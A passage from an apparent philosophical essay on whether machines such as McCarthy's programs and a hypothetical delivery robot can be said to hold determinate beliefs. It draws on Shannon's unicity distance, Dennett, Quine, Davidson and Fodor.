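The other puzzle is the English sentence "An optimist is a guy without much experience", with the name of its author, Don Marquis. Together they have 47 letters, well past the unicity distance. But d occurs only in "Don" and j does not occur at all, so one possible solution credits the remark to a Jon Marquis, though McCarthy may not have had that solution in mind. The formula for unicity distance assumes that wrong keys produce random letters, but a key that is wrong about one letter produces mostly correct text. A longer text therefore rules out unrelated readings long before it rules out small variants of the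 right one, and any new name in it may again have more than one possible reading.

McCarthy's "fringe variants" are of this kind. In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"*, he also wrote that one can change the proper names in a text, but that exchanging the first and third persons most likely won't work, because in too many places the context settles who is speaking. In his notes on *The Intentional Stance*, he rejected replacing "I" with "he" throughout an autobiography to disguise it, which Dennett had called a "cheap trick". McCarthy pointed out that this turns *I said, "I won't go"* into *He said, "He won't go"*, which changes the meaning. An extended text uses "I" in so many ways that no other word will fit them all.

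However, a small variant in the cipher can change the message greatly, as here, where one letter decides whether the prisoner is alive. If a robot guard stored the sentence and did nothing with it, both readings might be reasonably good. Under McCarthy's rule that a machine believes only what all the good ascriptions include, the guard would then believe neither. But suppose the guard also stops bringing meals to a prisoner when it stores a sentence of this form about him. The word now affects what the guard does, and "strong" no longer fits. So how firmly an ascription fixes a belief depends on how much the program uses that belief, and even a very complex program may have beliefs that it hardly uses.

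### Evidence from people

McCarthy's other argument was that if radically different interpretations were possible, they would already show up as ambiguities about people we know. In his notes on *The Intentional Stance*, he described how people discover a smaller ambiguity of this kind. Two people can use a word differently for a long time without finding out, until a situation comes up in which the difference matters and they are surprised. McCarthy thought this was rare enough that we can go on believing we understand words in the same way. He added that it happens to children all the time, and that they are prepared to correct themselves.

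McCarthy's letter to Dennett contains an example. His thirteen-month-old son, Timothy, was just beginning to talk. Timothy said "ba-ba" when he was going somewhere, which an adult might take for a mispronounced "bye-bye". But he refused to say it when someone else was leaving, even when his family tried to get him to, so McCarthy concluded that it was the name of an event and not a greeting. The meaning of "wah-wah" was less clear. Timothy said it when he saw a dog, a cat or a picture of an animal, when he heard barking, and sometimes for no apparent reason.

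A few refusals were enough to rule out the natural reading of Timothy's "ba-ba" as a greeting, even though he had not yet learned how adults use the word. This partly answers the suspicion that people agree about each other's beliefs only because they share habits of interpretation. The answer is only partial because his family had to find a situation in which the two readings led them to expect different things. If two ascriptions lead to the same expectations in every situation, nothing that happens can count against one and not the other.

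### Dennett's richer thermostat

Someone breaking a cryptogram has only the text, but an observer of a robot can also see what the robot is connected to. Dennett built a similar argument on this in *True Believers*. He began with a thermostat to which someone has ascribed half a dozen beliefs about heat and the boiler. Dennett thought this was too many, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. In his view, we should say only that it can believe that something is too F or too G, and that it should do K to make the thing more F. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if an engineer attached it to other inputs and outputs.

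Dennett then gave the device an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably in a cold place if it is in Winnipeg in December. It buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and leaves fewer other jobs that the same device could perform. In logical terms, the class of models that fit its internal states (the different things those states could consistently be about) gets smaller. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though never in principle. Dennett said that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this very room, because we can't imagine anywhere else it would work.

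As a system becomes more complex, there are also fewer environments it can be moved between without its state changing. If someone moves a simple thermostat from a room to a water tank, it carries on as before, but a complex system would detect the change and go into a different state. Dennett compared this with Twin Earth, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet, which is exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. A Twin Earth could be very different from Earth without affecting how a thermostat worked, but it would have to be an almost perfect replica to keep a person from noticing the switch.

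McCarthy went further and denied that Putnam's planet was possible, because the laws of chemistry do not seem to allow another substance that behaves like water. He said this would matter little to a philosopher but would reassure an engineer. He also conceded that if many such substitutions occurred, they would endanger our ability to give words meanings at all.

In a note to *True Believers*, Dennett cited with approval McCarthy's analogy to cryptography, in which a longer cipher text is less likely to have two unrelated decipherings. But he allowed that two rival interpretations might predict the same person about equally well, and better than any others. He thought the possibility of radically different interpretations was important in theory but negligible in practice for human beings.

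Dennett later illustrated this with a crossword that has two complete solutions. The strong constraints in a crossword make a single solution hugely probable, but his example shows that they don't guarantee it. Most letters belong to one word across and another down, so anyone composing a second solution has to change many words at once and make them all fit. The m in *mort* was so easy to replace because it belongs to only one word.

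Dennett's argument works well against readings that place the device somewhere else. Once McCarthy's airport program controls a real car with cameras, it can't be planning a bicycle ride to the station. The argument is weaker against readings that keep the device where it is but describe its situation differently, such as the swapped ascription, which places the delivery robot between the same two buildings in the same rain. Adding sensors will help only if the extra beliefs and actions are hard to swap along with the rest. They often will be, as when the robot has to answer questions about the weather or dry its parcels, but we would have to check this for each machine.

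### Leaving the edges open

McCarthy did not claim that every belief of every machine has one correct description. In 1983, he gave the name "ascriptionism" to the doctrine that things have mental qualities only in the sense that someone can usefully ascribe them. He compared a child who says what Fido thinks to a physicist who ascribes entropy or momentum, which no one can observe directly. He therefore thought that questions about the boundaries of belief had no answers, and he wanted researchers to study the central cases instead.

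This narrows what the cryptogram argument has to prove, but it also makes the argument more important. If belief were an intrinsic property, a machine might have one set of beliefs even if two ascriptions were equally useful. On McCarthy's doctrine, usefulness is the only basis for choosing between them.

McCarthy left much open when he discussed other people's puzzle cases. In one, a frog snaps at a lead pellet as if it were a fly. One could attribute the mistake to its eye or its brain, or describe the frog simply as an eater of dark objects. McCarthy thought "you can have it however you like", except that the last description explains less than one that gives the frog a desire to satisfy its hunger. Facts about the frog's design might still settle part of the question. If the brain rejects some of the dark spots that the eye passes on, the eye is better described as a detector of dark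 objects than of flies.

In another of Dennett's examples, people use the word "glug" for the gas that burns in their swamps, which is methane, the only flammable gas they know. Dennett said there was no fact of the matter about whether they would be wrong to call acetylene "glug" too. McCarthy replied that the speakers would make the distinction if it became relevant, for example when they bought cooking stoves. But that would be a decision about how to use the word from then on, and would not show what it had meant before. The two hardly disagree about such borderline cases, since McCarthy's own history of the word "gas" supports Dennett. McCarthy observed that, after a discovery, we may find that the earlier uses of a word were too narrow, too broad or inconsistent.

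### Is the interpretation shorter than the program?

Shannon's result holds only under certain conditions. The most important, which McCarthy mentioned in his letter, is that the key must be substantially shorter than the information in the message. The one-time pad, a cipher whose key is random and as long as the message, does not meet this condition. Suppose an enemy intercepts the letters HXUB. If the key is QXMO, which tells the receiver how far to shift each letter back, the message is RAIN. If the key is PKGF, it is SNOW. Every four-letter word has a key that produces it, and all the keys are equally likely, so the enemy learns nothing about what the message says, as Shannon proved. A longer message does not help, because each new letter adds 4.7 bits to the key and at most 3.2 bits of redundancy that could help identify it.

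Whether interpreting a program is like this depends on what the observer may put in his rule. The form of McCarthy's table B allows an observer to read a stored symbol as "rain" in one state and "parcel" in the next. A rule with that much freedom is like a one-time pad, because the observer can make up almost any coherent story and choose the ticks to match, as long as the story agrees with what the program receives from the world and does to it.

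McCarthy's criteria don't clearly prevent this, because most of them apply to the story. The criterion of economy limits the number of beliefs and how much they change, but not the complexity of the rule for ascribing them. Only his preference for a rule that covers a whole family of machines pushes towards simpler rules. The cryptogram argument needs a stronger requirement, for example that a stored symbol means the same thing wherever the program uses it.

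With that requirement, an interpretation is like a dictionary that assigns one concept to each symbol. Suppose an observer can read each symbol in a program as any one of 10,000 concepts, which is a choice of about 13.3 bits. Suppose also that a random choice of concepts makes a given stored sentence sensible one time in a thousand, so that each sentence supplies about 10 bits of constraint. Choosing an interpretation for a program with 12 symbols then takes 160 bits, which 16 sentences supply. The airport program, with roughly a dozen symbols and a dozen sentences, falls a little short, like a cryptogram of 20 letters. A program with 1,000 symbols and 100,000 sentences needs 13,300 bits and has a million. These figures are invented, but with any such figures the result depends on how often the program reuses its symbols, so size alone is not enough if every new sentence is about something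 new.

The estimate also assumes that the wrong dictionaries are random, but the bicycle reading is not. It changes *car*, *driving* and *airport* together so that each sentence stays sensible. Shannon recognised the same problem in ciphers. The redundancy of a language normally rules out wrong keys, but someone who knows the language can design a cipher in which every key produces text that fits the language's patterns, so the solution never becomes unique. The rivals that philosophers propose are also designed, so their improbability under random choice is a weak argument against them, though a better argument that an engineer will not come across one by accident.

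The remaining condition is that the solver knows the language of the message. Shannon remarked that our estimates of which messages are probable would be almost meaningless for a communication between Martian invaders. Similarly, interpreting a program requires a sense of which sets of beliefs and goals are plausible. Some philosophers deny that this could ever be enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the thesis of indeterminacy implies that there can never be one correct way of determining what someone means and believes. McCarthy's argument is about probability, so even if it succeeds, it does not refute this claim about what is possible in principle.

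But he has a good reply on the practical question. People build robots to deal with desks, cars and rain, so the observer has more to go on than someone listening to Martians. Shannon thought that in practical cases only extreme errors about which messages are probable would do much harm. The observer can also count made-up languages and case-by-case rules toward the length of an interpretation. If someone claims that a chemistry book is a novel in another language, the grammar and dictionary of that language are part of the key and may well be longer than the book. Shannon gave similar advice about the "ciphers" that people had found in Shakespeare. We can trust a solution that works for much more text than the unicity distance, but we should be suspicious if the text is short relative to the freedom the solver allowed himself.

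A long interpretation can still be constrained. Shannon noted that a cipher usually has a unique solution even when the key is as long as the message, if the key is itself a meaningful English text. So McCarthy can allow a detailed interpretation of a complex program, as long as most of the detail follows from a few general rules.

McCarthy seems to have had something like this in mind when he imagined Putnam doubting whether Descartes's apparent memories were really about the past. He wrote that Putnam would not be able to think of another interpretation that made sense of the whole structure of beliefs, and that a cryptographer, with help from Kolmogorov and Chaitin, could assure him that another predictive interpretation was very unlikely. The mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin measured the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.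 On that measure, a rule that changes the meaning of "rain" from state to state is more complex than one that keeps it fixed. There are now proofs about whether a preference for short rules always favours the right beliefs.

McCarthy did not work any of this out for an actual program. In 1980, he expected it would almost certainly be impossible in practice either to find a substantially different interpretation or to prove that there was none. The file containing his letter to Dennett ends with notes to himself, including a reminder to go through Shannon's theory in more detail.

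## The view that several interpretations can be equally correct

McCarthy expected that a complex program would almost never have a serious rival ascription, but some philosophers would accept one. They hold that a belief is whatever a good interpretation would ascribe, and that two interpretations can be equally good. On this view, if the built-in sentences and an entirely different set satisfied a definition of belief equally well, the definition would not be at fault, because no further fact about the program would make only one set correct.

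In *Interpretivism*, Byrne examines the first half of this view, which he finds in Dennett and Davidson. According to interpretivism, someone believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information would judge that he does. The interpreter is an idealised human who never loses concentration or gets the physical facts wrong. She has to work out the person's beliefs from other evidence, since the theory would be trivial if she knew them from the start.

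Byrne also explains how an interpretivist should describe a tie. Suppose two delivery robots are physically identical and work in identical surroundings, and the built-in and swapped ascriptions are equally good for both. On Byrne's account, the interpreter should say it is indeterminate whether each robot believes it is raining, rather than say that one does and the other doesn't. McCarthy's intersection rule implies instead that neither robot believes it, because one of the good ascriptions leaves that belief out.

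### Quine's two arguments

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that such ties are unavoidable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his thought experiment, in which a translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". To test the guess, she says "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear and when an owl appears, and notes whether the speaker agrees. Eventually she is confident that whatever prompts him to accept "Gavagai" would prompt her to accept "Lo, a rabbit".

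But whenever a rabbit is present, so is an undetached part of a rabbit. "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part" therefore passes every test that "Lo, a rabbit" passes. The translator might point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal. However, to ask the question, the translator must already have translated "is the same as", and the words she uses might actually mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The speaker would then say yes even if "gavagai" meant an undetached part.

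So far this shows only that the translator cannot find out what "gavagai" refers to. To conclude that there is nothing to find out, Quine needed two more premises. The first is physicalism, the view that a question has an answer only if the physical facts settle it. The second is that the physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about how people are disposed to behave in observable circumstances. Those facts fit both translations, so neither is uniquely correct.

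We can reinterpret the delivery robot in the same way. Its symbol for a parcel could stand for a momentary stage in a parcel's history. When a routine checks that the parcel at the door is the same one that left the depot, we read "the same parcel" as "a stage of the same parcel". The robot's inferences and deliveries fit this reading just as well as the ordinary one. Every belief about parcels has strictly changed, but an engineer would hardly notice, because each sentence is still true or false in the same circumstances.

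Quine's other argument allows for larger differences between interpretations. Evidence never compels us to accept a particular scientific theory, because we can always keep a rival theory by adjusting some other assumption. So two theories, A and B, can fit all possible observations but disagree about what lies behind them. Two translators who both accept A could then agree on how to translate everything a speaker says about what he observes, while one attributes A to him and the other attributes B, and nothing in his behaviour would show which translator is right.

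The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every science faces this problem. Physicists also have to choose between theories that fit the evidence, and nobody concludes that there are no facts about physics. Quine replied that even after we accept a theory of nature and take it to settle what the world is like, the choice between translations remains open. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Kirk thought this reply works only if there are no facts about translation beyond the matching of observation sentences. In his view, anyone who grants that has already accepted indeterminacy, without needing the argument about rival theories.

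Kirk's point matters for programs because the person who wrote a program knows more about it than how it behaves. If the program's memory contains the formulas of theory A and none that belong only to theory B, that physical fact favours attributing A. Quine's translator has no such fact about the speaker. But the formulas don't help us choose between rabbits and rabbit-parts, or between parcels and their stages, because the same formula can be read either way. For built-in sentences, the more modest indeterminacy, about what terms refer to, is therefore harder to remove than the indeterminacy between theories.

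### What charity rules out and what it leaves open

Davidson, who had been Quine's student, replaced the translator with an interpreter, who must construct a theory that gives the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker who accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining nearby. Whether he accepts a sentence depends on what it means and on what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. She could suppose that the sentence means "It is dry" and that he is always wrong about the weather.

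Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter should make the speaker as intelligible as she can by treating him as rational and assuming that he shares most of her beliefs. She therefore assumes that he has noticed the rain, and concludes that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. Then she checks how he uses the same words in other sentences. This check rules out the proposal that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Both sides are true, but the speaker uses "Schnee" around snow and not around grass.

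Charity allows the interpreter to ascribe a false belief only if the error can be explained. If the speaker has been tricked, for example, a false belief may make better sense of what he does. McCarthy's seven criteria do not require such an explanation. Under the swapped ascription, every time rain hits the delivery robot's sensor, the robot believes that it is not raining and then avoids dry paths, for no reason that anyone can give. McCarthy's criteria made this ascription merely doubtful, but charity counts firmly against it.

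An interpreter of a sentence-storing program also has an advantage over Davidson's interpreter, who is allowed to know which sentences the speaker holds true. Byrne points out that this is already a fact about the speaker's mind, which conflicts with the aim of starting without any such facts. The interpreter of a program can instead check which sentences are stored in memory. Storage is only a rough substitute for holding a sentence true, as the idle sentence about Paris shows, but it is a physical fact.

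Even so, charity allows more than one interpretation. Davidson accepted that an interpreter can systematically change what all the words refer to without changing whether any sentence is true. He also described a case in which the choice of interpretation does change whether a sentence is true. Someone calls emeralds "blue". The interpreter can say that the speaker means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that he means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought she could choose either, provided she kept to it.

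The delivery robot can be in the same position. Suppose a lawn sprinkler wets its sensor on a sunny day. The sensor adds the sentence we have been reading as "It is raining", and the robot takes the covered walkway. We can say that the robot falsely believes it is raining, or that the sentence means "Water is falling from above" and the robot is right. Both readings are charitable, since if the robot is mistaken, the wet sensor explains why.

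Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. He did not infer from the existence of rival interpretations that meanings and beliefs are unreal. If he is right, two good ascriptions would be two ways of recording the same facts, so they would not be a problem for McCarthy.

### The artificial man

In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson considered an artificial man whose physical construction is completely known. By McCarthy's account, Davidson argued that even with this knowledge, no one could define the man's mental qualities in physical terms, and that psychology cannot be reduced to the physical sciences in any important sense.

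McCarthy accepted a weaker version of this conclusion but thought it needed no such argument. Engineers can build the same information-processing system from relays, neurons or electronic gates, so we cannot learn from physics which information processes exist. In that sense computer science is no more reducible to physics than psychology is. He took Davidson to be making the stronger claim that one could not define the artificial man's mental states even in terms of how the man is built from logical elements. McCarthy replied that Davidson's arguments rule out first-order structural definitions but do not apply to second-order ones.

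This is a good reply about reducibility. Davidson's interpreter judges a whole theory of the speaker's meanings and beliefs, and may have to revise the ascription of any one belief to make better sense of the rest. That is a reason to doubt that a first-order definition of belief exists. But McCarthy's β is a test of whole ascriptions, much as charity is, so Davidson could probably accept it.

But the reply does not show that only one ascription will satisfy β. McCarthy himself said that a second-order definition cannot guarantee this. If β works like radical interpretation, Davidson's emerald example is a reason to expect more than one ascription to satisfy it.

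Uniqueness may even be hard to combine with irreducibility. In 1953, the logician Evert Beth proved that if first-order axioms always fix which things a predicate applies to, given the meaning of their other terms, then the predicate can be explicitly defined in those terms. So if McCarthy's criteria were first-order axioms that always singled out one ascription, belief would have the general first-order definition that he thought impossible. He can avoid this result because his criterion of economy compares an ascription with every possible smaller one, which first-order axioms cannot generally express. He still needs a separate argument for uniqueness, and he offered the cryptogram analogy for this, not the reply to Davidson.

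### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, described a much simpler device, a soft-drink machine built in the United States with a mechanism for accepting quarters, which he called a "two-bitser" after the slang for 25 cents. A quarter puts it into a state he labelled Q, and we can take Q to mean that a US quarter is present. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q, and we count those cases as mistakes.

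Someone then moves the two-bitser to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not distinguish the two. In Panama, a quarter-balboa puts the mechanism into the same state as before, but this is now the correct response, and a US quarter counts as a slug. The words "Model A Two-Bitser" stamped on the device don't change which coin is correct.

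Dennett asked what the state means the first time a quarter-balboa produces it. He imagined that the device's counter still shows well over a million coins from its years in America, and asked whether that would decide the answer. His answer depended on why the device was there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though people may soon find a use for the device.

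Most philosophers would accept this about a coin machine. Dennett applied the same rules to people. He imagined a man, Jones, taken to a planet with "schmorses", which look just like horses but are a different species. When Jones sees one, does he wrongly think it is a horse, or rightly think it is a schmorse? Dennett's opponents insisted there must be an answer, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett held that when two interpretations of what a state is for are both well supported, there is no fact about which is correct.

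McCarthy thought such cases were rare and depended on symmetry. He gave a further answer when discussing another of Dennett's stories, in which Tom carves his initials in the men's room of a Shakey's pizza parlour in Riverside. His friends then drug him and take him to a Shakey's in Westwood, where he wakes up. Is his belief about where he carved his initials a true one about Riverside or a false one about Westwood? McCarthy (1989), in *Review of three books by Daniel Dennett*, compared the phrase "belief about" to a manufacturer's specification for an electronic component, which applies only under certain conditions. He thought asking which men's room Tom's belief is about violates the "design rules" for the phrase. Similarly, a robot's maker could guarantee that the robot's beliefs are about particular things as long as its owner uses it as specified.

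McCarthy conceded that this was not really contrary to Dennett's position. Both would say that the question has no ready answer for a device that someone has just moved. They disagree about how often anyone will have to answer it.

The coin machine is also weaker evidence for ties than it first appears. In McCarthy's predicate β(W, M, B), W includes the owner and the coins in circulation. One ascription is good in America and another in Panama, so the two are not tied in the same world, except perhaps on the day the device arrives in Panama. The example does establish that we cannot learn what a machine's states mean by inspecting the machine. Dennett needed a different argument to show that two ascriptions can be equally good for one machine in one place.

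### Two interpretations of Ella

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) began with pictures made of 900 dots. Each has five black bars on a white background, with some of the dots changed at random. Listing every dot transmits any such picture in 900 bits. If only a few dots have changed, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

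More than one pattern in the same data can pass this test. Jones sees plain bars and accepts a high error rate. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that also predicts some of what Jones dismisses as noise. If they bet on the next dot, and each allows for his own error rate when choosing odds, both can make money. Brown makes fewer mistakes, but Jones does less work and can place more bets.

Dennett then supposed that Brown and Jones are interpreting a woman called Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires. In their gravest disagreement, Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. Suppose, with invented figures, that out of 1,000 predictions both men get 850 right and 50 wrong, Brown alone gets 50 right, and Jones alone gets 50 right. Each has a success rate of 90%. If Brown turns out to be right about Ella's death, that is one of the 50 predictions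 that only he got right. Jones can point to 50 that only he got right, some about matters as trivial as whether she would order steak or lobster.

Brown and Jones stay tied only if there is no pattern in when each is right. If Brown were always right about serious decisions and Jones about meals, a third person could combine their methods and predict better than either. Dennett admitted that in many cases one interpretation would eventually prove more accurate, and claimed only that this need not always happen. Where it doesn't, the two interpretations predict different actions, and no deeper fact makes either the true account of what Ella believes.

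This view goes further than Davidson's. Davidson compared different interpretations to different temperature scales, but Dennett thought the comparison was flawed. Choosing Fahrenheit or Celsius doesn't change when someone expects water to freeze, whereas Brown and Jones differ in what they expect.

It also changes the cryptogram argument. A proposed solution to a cryptogram normally has to fit every letter, but Brown and Jones may each write off some of the evidence as noise. This makes fairly little difference when the rival solutions are unrelated. If we allow errors in a tenth of the letters, the unicity distance for simple substitution rises from about 28 letters to about 39, and a longer text stops helping only when we allow errors in nearly half the letters. But Brown's and Jones's interpretations are related, since they agree about most of Ella's mind. They are more like the two readings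 of the French message, in which the prisoner is dead or strong depending on one letter, except that a great deal of evidence bears on the difference between Brown and Jones without settling it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people's beliefs are formulas written in the brain, and that their behaviour is untidy because something interferes between the formulas and the behaviour. Dennett said that radical indeterminacy is a genuine possibility if Fodor's explanation is wrong. Something like Fodor's explanation is right for McCarthy's Advice Taker, because a programmer put formulas in its memory and they produce what it does. An observer can look at the formulas and see which of the program's actions follow from them and which come from a fault. Likewise, anyone who inspected the program that drew Dennett's dots would find the instruction to draw bars, separate from the noise.

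Dennett's partial answer was that even someone with good evidence about how a pattern arose can reasonably ignore that evidence and use the simplest description. This justifies using another ascription to predict the program's behavior, but it does not show that the formulas the designer built in are irrelevant to what the program believes.

### Does belief depend on the interpreter?

Many critics object that this view makes belief depend on the observer. In *True Believers*, Dennett sought a position between two ways of thinking about belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal matter that an observer can often guess very reliably. On the second, it is like having style or talent, where the judgement seems to depend partly on the judge.

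Byrne shows that interpretivism can avoid the simplest form of relativism. Its standard is an ideal interpreter, an idealised version of human beings as they actually are, so an actual interpreter who disagrees with her is mistaken. But the theory presupposes that the ideal interpreter has beliefs of her own, so Byrne concludes that it cannot explain what having a belief consists in. At most, it implies that the facts about belief always match the best judgements about it.

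Dennett's patterns exist whether or not anyone observes them, because a short description of the data either exists or doesn't. He thought creatures with other senses might perceive patterns that people miss. But he also said that when two patterns are equally real, the observer chooses which to use.

This defence works only if the test for a real pattern rules out enough patterns. McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that it does not. Data contain infinitely many patterns, and he sees no way to separate those that correspond to structures in the world from those that do not. If he is right, calling an ascription a real pattern does little to support it, and a rival to the built-in sentences would be easy to find but not very interesting.

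The philosophers Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock objected to Quine on other grounds. They argued that if meaning is indeterminate, it is indeterminate for the speaker too, so people do not know what they mean. This is hard to accept about people but less troubling for a program like the delivery robot, which has no opinion about what its sentences mean.

One can also side with Dennett about interpretation without accepting that several interpretations can be equally correct. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, maintained that Quine's thesis had almost nothing to do with Dennett's serious interests, and that Dennett made unnecessary opponents by defending it.

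### Finding the false belief

A more practical problem for a designer is that McCarthy's repairer tries to trace a fault to a false belief, and if there is no fact about which belief is false, it is unclear what he is looking for.

The robot takes the long way round because of a sprinkler. If its sentence means "It is raining", the belief is false and the repairer should fit a better rain sensor. If the sentence means "Water is falling from above", the belief is true, but the rule that this makes the path wet is wrong, because the sprinkler reaches only the robot's charging station. The repairer should then change the rule so that it applies only when water is falling over a wide area. Either repair could stop the robot from taking the walkway on sunny days.

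Someone who accepts ties can reply that the repairer already has the facts he needs about the machine. The sensor responds to sprinklers, the routine reads the sentence that the sensor adds, and changing either part will change the route. These facts are the same on both readings. The better repair depends on cost and on what the owner wants the robot to do, so the repairer can choose one without first settling what the robot believed.

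But this reply gives up part of what McCarthy wanted. He hoped the repairer could use the false belief to find the fault, and here the two readings point to different parts of the robot. In a note to *Real Patterns*, Dennett recalled a similar case. Two people agree exactly about what a device will do but think it is carrying out different programs. Each thinks it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which cases are the errors. Dennett said there is no answer to which program it is really running. A repairer still has to know which behaviour to correct, so he will probably ask what the designer intended.

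Debugging also favours some ascriptions over others. Both sprinkler readings are useful because each gives a meaning to the same stored sentence, which the repairer can find and delete. As with the time-sharing system, he would have little use for an ascription that matched nothing he could change. So even if belief is a matter of good interpretation, an engineer has a reason to count a match with the program's parts as one criterion of a good interpretation.

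### One good reading among others

McCarthy's embarrassment fits a view held by the philosopher David Lewis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that if two radically different interpretations met all our constraints perfectly, this would prove only that we had not yet found all the constraints. If a rival to the built-in sentences also fit the definition of belief, that would then be a sign that the definition was unfinished. Quine's followers can ask what the missing constraint would be based on. They should accept it if it reflects a fact about the program that the other criteria overlooked, but a constraint added only to get the answer we wanted would reflect our preference.

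On their view, the built-in ascription can be correct without being the only correct one. The designer has practical reasons to prefer it, since he already knows it, his notes use its vocabulary, and each of its beliefs matches an entry that he can edit. Davidson's comparison suggests he can say that, on his reading, the robot believes it is raining, just as he might give a temperature in Celsius. He need not follow McCarthy's intersection rule, which requires him to discard every belief that some other good reading omits. But he must not switch readings halfway through an explanation. If the readings differ as Brown's and Jones's do, someone using the other one will sometimes expect the robot to do something different.

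Other people may have equally good reasons to prefer another reading. Suppose the designer sells the robot to the owner of a greenhouse, where it never rains but overhead sprinklers run every morning. The owner reads the sensor's sentence as "The sprinklers are on". The robot keeps to the covered walkway while the sprinklers run, and on her reading its beliefs are nearly always true. The designer can tell her what he meant by the sentence, but on this view that does not make her wrong about what the robot believes.

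## The view that beliefs are sentences doing a job inside the program

The greenhouse owner and the designer both judged an interpretation by how well it made sense of what the robot did. Fodor and others thought belief depends instead on which sentences are inside the believer and what they do there. On this view, an ascription that corresponds to nothing inside the program is false, even if it predicts everything the program does.

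The philosopher Ned Block gave an example of why inner causes matter. The same arm movements could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on the mental state that caused them. Someone who could see only the movements could not tell which it was.

### The knowledge representation hypothesis

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, described what he called the knowledge representation hypothesis, an assumption that most AI researchers of his day shared. It holds that any machine that behaves intelligently will have parts that outside observers naturally read as statements of what the machine knows. It also holds that, whether or not anyone reads them that way, these parts play "a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge (quoted in Rapaport 2004, *The Knowledge-Representation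 Hypothesis*).

Smith used "formal" to mean that the machine responds to the shape of a symbol and not to what it stands for. If a programmer types (+ 2 3) into a system for LISP, the programming language McCarthy invented, the system returns 5. The process doesn't depend on the fact that "2" stands for the number two. Smith illustrated both conditions with an imagined program that knows dinosaurs were warm-blooded. It should contain an item that we would read as stating this fact, and that same item should lead the program to answer questions about dinosaurs' habitats as it does.

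In the delivery robot, "Rain makes the path wet" meets both conditions. The unused sentence about Paris meets only the first. The code that makes the robot prefer shorter routes affects what the robot does, but it meets only the second condition if nobody would naturally read it as a statement.

Smith distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis, that all knowing works this way, from a weak one, that someone could build a machine that does. He saw no reason to accept the strong version and was sceptical of the weak one. But McCarthy's worry was about programs whose designers have given them sentences to reason with. We can ask whether the two conditions hold in such a program without deciding whether they hold in people, or whether the program is intelligent.

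### Fodor's theory of belief

In "Propositional Attitudes" (1978), Fodor proposed that to believe p is to have an inner sentence that means p stored in the right way. The sentence is in a "language of thought", which he took to be innate and common to all humans. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* (1983), Stephen Stich gave the example of a Korean who believes that dry food is good for people. Aristotle believed this too, so on Fodor's theory they share an inner sentence, although one would express it in Korean and the other in Greek.

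On this theory, how a sentence is stored determines whether it is a belief or, say, a desire, and what it means determines which belief it is. Suppose the airport program kept its facts in one list and its goals in another. In the goal list, the formula *at(I, airport)* would be a goal, and the program would start searching for a way to achieve it. In the fact list, the same formula would be a belief that the man was already at the airport.

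Stich explained "stored in the right way" by imagining a tiny screen inside someone's head that displays English sentences. If the screen showed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, its sentences could hardly be the person's beliefs. Nor would it be enough for the screen to keep an accurate record, with "There is an elephant in front of me" appearing when an elephant comes into view and disappearing when it leaves. If a surgeon could remove the screen without affecting anything the person thinks or does, the sentences would only be a by-product of the beliefs.

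Now suppose an inference device scans the screen and, when it finds "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", adds "Sven loves pasta". We can test whether the second sentence contributes to the conclusion by covering it up and seeing whether the conclusion still appears. If the sentences also guide the person's actions in the right way, Stich thought we could safely say that having a belief consists in being related to one of them.

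Fodor's theory also explains how David can believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is a spy, even if Bart is the president of Yale. On this theory, that is no more puzzling than someone writing "Bart is a spy" on a blackboard without writing "The president of Yale is a spy."

Stich suspected that "sentence" was often little more than a metaphor in theories of this kind. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a later chapter of the same book, he suggested that these theories might claim only that beliefs are complex states whose parts can recur in other states. A person's concept of water, for example, is part of both the belief that water is H₂O and the desire for a glass of water. But a program like the Advice Taker literally contains sentences, which are formulas in its memory that a programmer can print out.

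### Looking inside the delivery robot

A designer can delete a sentence from a program and see what changes, as Stich imagined doing with the screen. If he deletes "Rain makes the path wet" from the delivery robot's memory, its routine no longer finds a rule connecting rain with the paths to avoid, and the robot takes the open path in the rain.

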